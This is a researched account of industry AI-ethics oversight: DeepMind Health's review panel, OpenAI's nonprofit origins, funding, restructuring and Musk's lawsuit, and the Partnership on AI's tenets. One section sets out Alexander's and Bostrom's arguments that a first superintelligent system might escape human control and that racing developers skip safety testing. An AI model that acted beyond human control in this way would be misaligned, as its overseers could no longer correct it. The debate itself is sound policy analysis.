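Mustafa Suleyman, who ran DeepMind's health work, chose the reviewers and wrote that he wanted people who would "yell at us". They included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet; Donal O'Donoghue, who had led NHS policy on kidney disease; and Eileen Burbidge, the chair of Tech City UK. The others were Mike Bracken, Martin Bromiley, Elisabeth Buggins, Matthew Taylor, Sir John Tooke and Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament whom the group elected as its chair.

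The panel planned to meet four times a year. Its members were unpaid at first, as a sign of independence, and they signed a short pledge instead of the usual non-disclosure agreement. Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some convincing. The reviewers could see anything except confidential patient records and could speak to the press at any time. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and for experts of their own choosing. The panel spent £59,315 in its first year, and DeepMind covered the difference (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017).

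These freedoms were unusual. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, Huppert recalls asking Microsoft's health business whether it would let outsiders audit its software and publish the results. Microsoft replied that it didn't need to, because it knew the software was secure.

The panel could not stop a project, and its only means of pressure was publicity. It also lacked some relevant expertise. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren’t clear how it uses health data* reports that Jon Baines, who chaired an association of data protection officers, generally approved of the panel's findings but wanted DeepMind to appoint a data protection specialist.

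### The 2017 report

The panel published its first report in the same week as the ICO's ruling. It had hired a firm to inspect the security of the app, the servers and the data centre. The firm found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity, and the panel published the firm's reports. The panel also asked a lawyer at Mills & Reeve whether DeepMind had broken data protection law or breached patients' confidence. The lawyer found no evidence that it had, reasoning that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor.

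This left the panel with little to say about the transfer itself. If the trust was the controller, it was responsible, and the reviewers had no authority over the trust and had not discussed the matter with it. They criticised the original agreement as unclear and left the rest to the ICO. They could examine DeepMind in detail, but the project's most serious failure involved both DeepMind and a partner outside their remit.

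Their advice on smaller matters had more effect. The table lists some of the problems they and their experts raised and what DeepMind had done about each by June 2018.

| Problem raised in 2017 | DeepMind's response |
|---|---|
| The public could not always see contracts with public bodies | Published its new contracts with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil |
| The security inspection found 11 weaknesses | Dealt with them to the panel's satisfaction, with some technical changes still to come |
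| DeepMind did too little to address public fears about Google | Started a user group of over 50 patients and carers and held a day-long public summit, but still explained its link to Google poorly |
| Doctors could misread the button "Will you see this person" | Replaced it with a choice of three responses |
| The app did not warn users when a phone lost its signal | Developed an alert |
| Phones might spread infection on wards | Left the matter to the hospitals |

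In *Independent Reviewers* (2017), DeepMind Health announced an advisory board of senior health experts and promised a system for logging every use of patient data. It agreed to pay each reviewer £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director in the NHS. The reviewers had asked for this because the unpaid work was taking more time than some of them could spare.

Other changes gave DeepMind more influence over the panel. By 2018 its head of applied AI had the final say on new members, and the reviewers had agreed to give at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. DeepMind could use this time to reply but had no right to block publication. The power over appointments was a more serious concern than the notice period, because DeepMind could use it to choose agreeable reviewers.

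### The question about Alphabet

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) shifted its focus from DeepMind's past conduct to whether the company's promises would last. It drew up 12 principles for companies that work with health data, including a limit on profits from public services and a duty to follow the spirit of the law. DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it against these principles every year.

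The reviewers found no plan to sell patient data or use it for advertising, but they could not tell how DeepMind Health meant to make money. They asked what would happen if Alphabet ordered DeepMind Health to break its promises, or if a new chief executive dropped them. The law would still apply, but much of what DeepMind had offered, including the panel itself, went beyond what the law required. The reviewers therefore urged DeepMind Health to "look at ways of entrenching its separation" from its owners.

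The panel also found one of DeepMind's promises hard to interpret. DeepMind's website said that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", yet a breast cancer research project was going to use Google's cloud. The panel thought Google's cloud was very secure and did not object to its use, but it asked DeepMind to explain the promise in simple language.

DeepMind's clinical lead, King, replied to the panel in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (2018). King promised more clarity about the contracts that bound DeepMind and said the hospitals remained in full control of their data. This did not address the panel's main worry, about promises that no contract covered. King said DeepMind was still working on its business model and announced no new protection against Alphabet.

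### Google takes over

Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. DeepMind kept the medical research. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel had been designed for a British business and was "unlikely to be the right structure" now that Streams was becoming a global product. The panel had lasted two and a half years, and Huppert confirms that neither DeepMind's researchers nor Google Health, which took over the applied work, used a similar arrangement afterwards.

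Critics saw the plan to make Streams a Google product as a broken promise. In July 2017 a DeepMind spokeswoman had said that patient data "has never been – and will never be – linked to Google products or services", according to Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* quotes Powles, who called the move "trust demolition". DeepMind replied that the hospitals would keep strict control of patient data and decide how to use it.

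That reply had some merit, because the hospitals could refuse to move. ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* (2018) reports that only Yeovil, of the six involved, refused, saying it did not need Streams at the time. Google could also run the app without combining medical records with its users' accounts. But most people would have taken the 2017 promise to mean that Google would stay out, and on that reading DeepMind broke it. The hospitals kept their contractual rights, but the panel had no such protection and ceased to exist.

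The panel's reports do not suggest that it criticised DeepMind just to look independent. Outside reviewers can have an incentive to do so, because those who find no fault may look like friends of the company. The panel knew this, and wrote in 2017 that it would have failed if people saw its members as "uncritical cheerleaders". But its reports contain a lot of praise, the lawyer it hired cleared DeepMind, and the 2018 report called the company a leader in its field for involving the public. The panel's sharpest question, about Alphabet, also turned out to be a good one.

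The argument fits the press coverage better. Huppert says that journalists were used to sanitised company reports, so they treated the panel's criticisms as hints of something worse. TechCrunch, for example, reported that the panel had warned of "excessive monopoly power". The reviewers had raised this as a possible danger, but said they were encouraged by DeepMind's use of open standards, which would make it easier for hospitals to switch suppliers. A company that expects such coverage has less reason to invite honest reviewers.

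Huppert calls the results "a mixed bag". He thinks the panel improved DeepMind Health but did not last long enough, or become well known enough, to win the public's trust. He also found a drawback in having no secrecy agreement, which was that DeepMind could tell the reviewers about its own affairs but not about Alphabet's, which Alphabet required it to keep confidential. The reviewers could ask whether Alphabet might override DeepMind's promises, but they could not find out what Alphabet was planning. DeepMind's main ethics board had the opposite problem, since its members could discuss confidential matters but the public heard nothing from them.

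### DeepMind Ethics & Society

On 3 October 2017, three months after the ICO's ruling, DeepMind set up a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society. Its leaders, Legassick and Harding (2017), wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that "technology is not value neutral" and argued that the people who build it must take responsibility for its effects. Verity Harding had run public policy for Google's European business and Sean Legassick was a technology consultant, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017).

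The unit dealt mostly with AI ethics in general. The Verge (2017) lists bias, the economic effects of automation and the problem of giving AI systems human values among the unit's topics. It had eight full-time staff and hoped to have about 25 within a year. It also had six unpaid outside fellows, including Nick Bostrom, and planned to work with two academic groups, the AI Now Institute in New York and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. DeepMind said the first research would appear in early 2018. According to TechCentral.ie's *Google’s DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017), the unit would also pay for outside research and hold public events, and promised to be open about whom it funded.

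Such research can be useful, but it differs from inspection. Bostrom and the other fellows were there to advise on a research programme, whereas Huppert's panel had read DeepMind's unredacted contracts and sent its own experts into the data centre. The unit seems to have outlasted the panel. DeepMind's podcast episode *AI for everyone* introduces Harding as co-lead and recommends an exhibition that was open until October 2020. By then Google was running Streams without outside reviewers.

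## OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory backed by companies

Unlike DeepMind, whose owner could overrule its founders and health reviewers, OpenAI had no owner or shareholders when it began as a nonprofit laboratory on 11 December 2015. Its backers, who included Amazon's cloud business and the Indian technology company Infosys, said they had committed $1 billion, but the nonprofit received about 13% of that in donations. By 2019 it had set up a company to take investors' money, and the largest investor, Microsoft, had an effective veto over major decisions.

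### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI (2015) promised to develop AI for the good of all people, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders expected machines to eventually match people at almost every intellectual task but could not say when. By then, they wanted there to be a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

Ilya Sutskever, one of the creators of AlexNet, became OpenAI's research director. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same job at OpenAI. Elon Musk co-chaired the organization with Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in start-ups.

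OpenAI's promise to publish was looser than its promise to be a nonprofit. It said it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share its patents, "if any", with the world. This wording did not oblige it to release any particular result.

The donors were Altman, Brockman, Musk, Reid Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research, Y Combinator's nonprofit. OpenAI did not announce how much each had promised or when they would pay. It expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the $1 billion in the next few years.

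Some reporters wrote as if the donors had already given the money they pledged. Higginbotham (2015) wrote in Fortune's *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* that several technology giants had "banded together to invest $1 billion". Amazon was the only technology giant among the donors, most of whom were individuals. The Next Web highlighted the laboratory's open research and shared patents, and reported that it had nearly $1 billion in funding.

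Academics were more interested in what OpenAI had left out. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who had written about Google's secret ethics board in 2014, asked "who gets to define what the good outcome is?" In remarks reproduced by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015), Lin noted that some backers had libertarian views the public might not share, and said that removing the profit motive would not stop things from going wrong. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2015) made a more practical objection in *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing*, calling open algorithms only a first step because the companies would still hold the data from which AI systems learn.

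### How the founders planned it

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails that came out years later, when Musk sued OpenAI. Both sides released them to help their case, so the selection is partial, but the emails are still the best record of what the founders intended.

Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He added that if it was "going to happen anyway", it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world.

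A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was unclear. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. They would also keep discussing which work to release. Musk answered, "Agree on all." About two months later, he hosted DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX.

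By 20 November the plan had changed to a board of Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. Altman proposed a bylaw under which nobody could release technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity" without the board's consent. Researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule.

This was a real veto, which few ethics boards of the period had. But it applied only to releasing a technology, not to building it, and the three founders would have had a majority of the five votes. Someone would also have had to recognise a technology as dangerous before the board could consider it. OpenAI did not mention the bylaw in its announcement. Its early board also differed from the plan. The tax filing for 2016 lists Musk, Altman and the chief operating officer, Chris Clark, as directors, and Sutskever only as research director.

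Musk already doubted the legal structure and replied that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. The founders had planned to raise $100 million, but on 22 November Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing $1 billion and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

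So the founders chose the figure partly for its effect on recruits. Musk wrote on 8 December that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the new staff, and asked Musk to approve raises of $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later wrote that Facebook had verbally offered one founding member, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. After the raise, OpenAI was offering its founding researchers $275,000, so it had to persuade them with its purpose and the freedom to publish.

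### What the donors gave

The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show how much money reached the nonprofit.

| Year | Donations | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $1.4 million |

The donations total $133.2 million. The donors had pledged $1 billion but set no deadline, and OpenAI had said it would spend slowly, so the shortfall alone does not prove that the donors broke their word. After 2019 OpenAI raised money from investors instead, and so nobody ever asked the donors for the rest.

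OpenAI wanted to raise $100 million in 2018 but raised just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Altman testified that the staff had been running the organisation "on a shoestring". OpenAI would not have struggled to raise $50 million if its donors had really set aside $1 billion.

Musk gave $38 million, according to *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (Ortutay, 2026). That is about 29% of the total, and far less than he would have owed if OpenAI had held him to his email. OpenAI (2024) puts his share at less than $45 million and the other donors' at more than $90 million. *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle* reports his testimony that he gave $5 million a quarter and, for a time, paid $3 million a year in rent for the main office. Legal Reader repeats his claim that he supplied about 60%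 of the early funding, but that figure can only refer to a shorter period than the six years in the table.

YC Research, one of the organisations named at the launch, never donated anything, according to TechStory's account of the filings. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that the nonprofit's 2016 application for tax-exempt status listed a $10 million loan from Altman among its assets. AWS, also named at the launch, was a major donor but gave much of its help as discounted computing. American charities do not normally count discounted services as donations on their tax forms, so the $133.2 million may leave out some of what Amazon gave.

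### What Amazon and Microsoft wanted in return

AI laboratories need a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and they mostly rent it from cloud companies. Amazon agreed to supply OpenAI with $50 million of compute for $10 million, according to an internal Microsoft presentation from August 2016 that GeekWire found in the court files. The discount was worth $40 million at list prices, but it probably cost Amazon less, since a cloud company's prices include its profit and some of its machines would otherwise be idle.

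In return, Amazon wanted publicity. Altman complained to Musk in August 2016 that Amazon had become difficult about the contract terms, "especially on marketing commits". He also thought Amazon's technology was not very good.

Microsoft had wanted a place in the project from the start. On 12 December 2015, the day after the announcement, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote to his team, "Did we get called to participate?" and added that AWS "seems to have sneaked in there". He wondered how OpenAI could be truly open if it was tied to Amazon's cloud. This was a fair point, but Nadella also had a commercial interest in making it, because Microsoft was trying to catch up with AWS with its own five-year-old cloud platform, Azure.

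OpenAI's contract with Amazon came up for renewal in September 2016, and Microsoft's staff prepared slides explaining why Microsoft should take over the contract. They saw a chance to win a well-known customer from Amazon, and they expected the deal to bring "thought leadership" in AI, a "halo effect" for Azure's new graphics processors (the chips best suited to deep learning), and a new audience of developers and start-ups. They noted in the slides that OpenAI was a nonprofit with no need to make money. Its nonprofit status was supposed to keep commercial interests out of the research, but it made OpenAI more useful to Microsoft as an advertisement.

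Under the draft terms, Microsoft would provide OpenAI with $60 million of compute over three years for $10 million. OpenAI would test three Microsoft products, suggest improvements and help "evangelize" them to other researchers. It would promote Azure as its preferred public cloud, and Altman would appear with Nadella at a Microsoft conference to announce the partnership.

Musk wrote that the terms "made me feel nauseous". He would accept spare computing time and did not mind people knowing about it, but he did not want OpenAI to promote anything. Altman replied that he had reacted the same way and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the clause. Four days later Microsoft offered a $50 million deal that did not require OpenAI to promote Microsoft's products and that either side could end at any time. Musk accepted on condition that Microsoft did not use it in "active messaging", and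 said that not looking like a Microsoft marketing tool was worth more than $50 million.

The founders deserve some credit for negotiating away the most awkward obligations, but Microsoft still got much of the publicity it wanted. In November the two organisations announced their partnership in a blog post about plans to "democratize artificial intelligence", and OpenAI made Azure its main cloud platform.

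In June 2017 Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers so that OpenAI could train a system to beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, thought the publicity would help Azure but told Nadella, "I won't take a complete bath to do it." OpenAI rented the computers from Google instead, although Altman had proposed the laboratory two years earlier to keep Google from reaching advanced AI first.

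### Whether sharing AI makes it safer

OpenAI's founders believed AI would be safer if many people had it. The journalist Steven Levy interviewed Musk and Altman for the launch, and Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes the conversation at length. Musk preferred a world with many AI systems to one with a few, and wanted each to extend the will of an individual. Altman expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence, but said everyone, not "just Google", would be able to use them. When Levy asked whether this would also help a Dr. Evil, Altman replied that most people are good and that their many AI systems could restrain the occasional bad one. A single dominant system would have no such opposition if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

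This balance-of-power argument depends on AI systems having roughly equal abilities, on people being able to control them, and on defence being about as easy as attack. If one system can quickly become far more capable than the rest, the others cannot restrain it. If nobody can control a powerful system, distributing copies of it only spreads the danger.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, attacked the assumptions about equality and control six days after the launch. He thought Levy's question about Dr. Evil missed the main danger, that nobody would be able to control the first superintelligent machine. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who spends years testing an AI for safety, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the tests saves time. Safety-minded people had hoped that the best researchers would all join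 Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can download the work, add computers and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing.

Alexander was most worried about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from animal-level to superhuman ability within weeks or months, leaving ordinary people no time to acquire systems of their own. He accepted that openness made sense if progress was slow and control was easy, because the main question then would be who owned the AI. But he did not think a monopoly was bad enough to justify the risk of openness. He noted that people had feared Microsoft would dominate computing for ever, but competitors had overtaken it.

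Alexander's dismissal of the risk of monopoly is the weakest part of his essay. A company that controlled AI capable of doing most human work would have much more power than one that sold operating systems, and a government might depend on it too heavily to break it up. Even if he is wrong about monopoly, however, his case against publishing holds as long as the risk of losing control is large and the careless developer is close behind.

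Bostrom (2016) discussed the subject more fully in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Although he thanked all three founders of DeepMind, OpenAI's main rival, for comments on the paper, he expected openness to be mostly good in the short term, because more people could use existing methods at little cost. He also thought openness would make a small group less likely to take all the benefits of advanced AI. He favoured openness about safety methods and a laboratory's goals.

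His main concern was that publishing code and science would make the race closer near the end. Suppose a control method takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is ready. A developer with a year's lead has time to do this, but one whose rivals are a month behind must either skip the work or let them win. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The more developers are near the front, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards.

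Bostrom also doubted that many AI systems would restrain one another. If laboratories used the same published code, they might all reproduce the same flaw, and their systems would then fail together. Even a balance between different systems might not protect people. He pointed out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet.

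A simple model in a footnote shows how publishing changes who can win. It assumes that building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and that each researcher has any given idea at an average rate of *r* per year. Within *y* years, one person has a particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a team of *n* people, the probability for each idea rises to *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the individual to succeed.

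If a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea, for example, a team of ten has a 65% chance. If the AI needs five ideas and everyone works in secret, the team is nearly 12,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to build it. If others have already published four of the five, the team is only 6.5 times as likely. Openness therefore helps small groups catch up with large ones, as OpenAI wanted, but it also gives a careless small group a much better chance of being first.

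The model leaves out computing power. Bostrom thought that when everyone knows the same methods, computing power and data matter more, and rich companies and governments have the most of both. In that case, publishing ideas would do little to stop Google from dominating AI. OpenAI's experience soon supported this view.

Some people who worried about AI disagreed with the critics. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Alexander that people needed to know what AI was for and how it worked, and he hoped to turn public opinion against large secret projects. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement within the AI safety community and thought many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrated power. A forum post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, objected to the laboratory's existence as well as its publishing. It argued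 that DeepMind became more dangerous once it had a credible competitor to race against.

So far AI has improved over years rather than weeks, and several companies have remained close competitors. This resembles the world Musk and Altman described more than Alexander's hard takeoff. But it is also the close race Bostrom feared, in which a laboratory that pauses for safety work risks losing its lead.

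### What the founders said in private

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court files sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and told him that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever accepted that in a hard takeoff, sharing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. He wrote, "As we get closer to building AI, it will make sense to start being ..."

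Sutskever said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He told Musk it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI later cited this exchange as proof that Musk had never expected it to give away AGI. The exchange does prove that, and Altman's June 2015 plan to discuss what to withhold supports the same conclusion. But Altman had publicly told Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone", which is hard to reconcile with keeping the science secret.

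The founders did not completely hide the exception. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at Wired, saying that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He promised to give away the benefits of all the research. The draft did not mention that openness helped with hiring.

A small change in the launch announcement suggests that the founders had trouble deciding how much caution to express. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the text as the Future of Life Institute copied it on the day it came out. In that version, OpenAI wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". When Alexander quoted the same sentence on 17 December, it ended at "possible", as it now does on OpenAI's website. Nobody at OpenAI has explained the removal of "safely", which was the main exception to the promise.

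### The search for more money

In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that researchers could now combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, so a competitive laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. The next month Sutskever asked to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He also thought someone could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, up to ten times the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI.

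The founders concluded that donors would never give enough. On 13 July Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer, and said that he and Sutskever agreed. According to notes of a September call, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, Musk wanted to turn the laboratory into some kind of corporation that was still "essentially" philanthropic. He said it was vital to "not lose moral high ground".

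OpenAI's founders could not agree on who would control the planned company. Musk wanted to own most of the shares and be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. On 15 September 2017, his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose.

Five days later Brockman and Sutskever objected that the plan could leave Musk with absolute control over AGI. In the emails that OpenAI (2024) published that December, they reminded him that he had founded the laboratory for fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". They argued that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They also told Altman that they had been unable to fully trust his judgement during the talks, because they did not understand why he wanted to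 be chief executive.

Musk ended the discussion within minutes. He told them to leave or continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Reid Hoffman then helped pay for salaries and operations. In January 2018 Musk judged that OpenAI was bound to fail against Google and proposed making it part of Tesla. The others refused, and he left in February.

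In March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, heard about OpenAI's commercial plans and wondered whether its big donors knew. He wrote to Nadella and others that he could not imagine the donors had paid for an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott, who had no reason to defend the donors, raised this concern a year before OpenAI restructured.

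In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, which the nonprofit would govern. Investors could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion in exchange for exclusive cloud rights and a licence to use OpenAI's technology commercially. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had persuaded its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the company was falling behind Google.

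The cap was meant to protect the public purpose, but Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, noted that it was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining" or "terribly altruistic". Microsoft also gained a veto over mergers, changes of structure and other major decisions, because these required approval from a majority of the investors by amount contributed, and Microsoft had put in 85% of the money. It obtained this power to protect its investment, whereas Google's external council and DeepMind's health reviewers never received a comparable veto.

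OpenAI also became less open. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, a move Musk called "the opposite of open". The nonprofit survived, but its spending fell from more than $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019 as the work moved to the company. In October 2025 an agreement with regulators left the nonprofit's board in charge of the business. According to WTOP, OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at $130 billion, nearly a thousand times what its donors had given. The laboratory's research, however, is no longer free from a need for financial return.

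### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, while running a competing company, xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit, and Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever, that Musk's donations came without conditions, and that he himself had wanted a for-profit company as long as he could control it.

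In January 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, found enough evidence for a trial. She said there was ample evidence that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure. She also cited "considerable evidence" that Microsoft knew of possible wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

After a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, gives the time limit as three years. Musk had testified that he only concluded around late 2022 that OpenAI was breaking the deal. But OpenAI had sent him an advance copy of the 2019 announcement, and he responded only by asking it to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company.

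The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduces, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether the founders had made a binding promise in 2015 or whether OpenAI had broken it. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. He would have to overcome the finding on timing before any court considered the promise itself, and the judge thought the evidence for that finding was so strong that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

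## The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced on 28 September 2016, nine months after the launch of OpenAI. Apple joined four months later. The companies made this commitment jointly, having made their earlier ones separately. They gave outsiders half the seats on the board but did not promise to follow its recommendations.

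### Private talks between competitors

The founders were research scientists at companies that competed directly. According to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016), they had been talking for about a year and began discussing a joint nonprofit in early 2016. One of them was Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had started the One Hundred Year Study.

The New York Times made the talks public on 1 September in *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. Four people involved, none authorised to speak publicly, told the newspaper that the group wanted to ensure AI research benefited people. The researchers had discussed jobs, transport and warfare. The newspaper also reported that people in the industry worried about regulators writing rules for their AI work, so they were trying to design an organisation that would police itself.

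The mathematician Cathy O'Neil criticized the talks two days later in *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings* (2016), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She objected that outsiders could not see how unnamed insiders at enormously powerful companies thought about harm or about who suffered it. "This should be an open, public discussion," she wrote.

Horvitz gave a different motive. He said that exaggerated talk about AI's dangers had become an "echo chamber of anxiety". According to techyes, this helped push him and his colleagues to act. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, also thought the companies wanted to calm public fears, some of which he considered rational, such as the fear of losing jobs. The founders may well have cared about the problems too. But a company that wanted to calm the public or discourage regulators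 had reason to join a respectable body even if it did not expect to change its conduct.

### What the companies announced

The companies launched the Partnership at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. Horvitz and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind became interim co-chairs. The other company representatives were Yann LeCun of Facebook, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Ralf Herbrich of Amazon and Greg Corrado of Google.

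TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016) reprints the press release. The founders promised to conduct research, recommend best practices and publish their work under an open licence. They would supply money and researchers, and share the leadership equally with people from outside the companies, on a board with one seat for each of five companies and five for outsiders. Google and DeepMind counted as one company, although DeepMind, whose founders wanted more independence from Google, had asked to take part separately. The two still share a seat, which alternates between them each year.

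The companies pledged money for several years but did not say how much, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. Horvitz told Xconomy that the partnership would be "fiercely independent".

The press release also said that the Partnership "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". This applied only to the Partnership, and each company kept its own lobbyists. Horvitz expected the research to help lawmakers see where regulation might be appropriate, so the founders planned to influence policy indirectly.

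eWeek reported that the group would publish details of all its discussions and meetings. In Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, DeepMind called for "new models of open collaboration and accountability". At the time, DeepMind was still refusing to say who sat on its own ethics board. The Partnership did not keep its meetings as open as the founders had suggested. It now holds quarterly programme meetings for partners only.

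Many scientists welcomed the launch. Nick Bostrom found it "encouraging that the industry is taking the initiative" (quoted in Conn, 2016, *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*). Hager, in *World’s Largest Technology Companies Create Historic Partnership on AI*, hoped it would bring universities more money, because industry paid for only about 10% of academic computing research. The Partnership collected other tributes on its website, including one from Subbarao Kambhampati, president of the field's main scientific society, who said the society was "delighted" and joined the board four months later. McGill University's *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016) was less enthusiastic, noting that the website had little information about how the Partnership would proceed and that its events page was blank.

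### Eight tenets

The founders also published eight tenets. Partnership on AI's *Tenets* gives the full text, which the table shortens.

| Tenet | What would clearly break it |
|---|---|
| 1. Seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible | Nothing definite |
| 2. Educate and listen to the public, and answer its questions | Ignoring the public altogether |
| 3. Commit to open research and discussion about what AI means for ethics, society, the economy and the law | Suppressing such research |
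| 4. Believe that AI research should be accountable to a broad range of people | Nothing, because it states a belief |
| 5. Include representatives of business | Having no business members |
| 6. Work to protect privacy, respect everyone whom AI affects, keep researchers socially responsible, make AI reliable, and oppose AI that would violate human rights or international conventions | Building or selling AI that violates human rights |
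| 7. Believe that people should be able to understand AI systems | Nothing, because it states a belief |
| 8. Strive for cooperation and trust among AI scientists | Nothing definite |

A company could break the second, third and sixth tenets, and the Partnership as a whole could break the fifth. The Partnership could easily keep the fifth because companies had founded it. The second requires so little that any large company with a public relations department would satisfy it.

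The sixth tenet is the most demanding. Its clause on reliability commits members to "ensuring" that AI is robust and trustworthy. Taken literally, this would put every company with a faulty product in breach, so the founders can hardly have meant it that way. The clause on human rights is more useful, because it requires members to oppose both the development and the use of technologies that would violate those rights. But the founders did not appoint anyone to decide what counted as a violation. Some members thought facial recognition for mass surveillance did, while others sold facial recognition to the police.

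During the drafting, Horvitz got the impression that lawyers at some of the other companies were checking what the wording might mean for business, but he told Xconomy that he didn't think anyone felt the final text was a compromise. This is plausible, since the text required so little of the people approving it.

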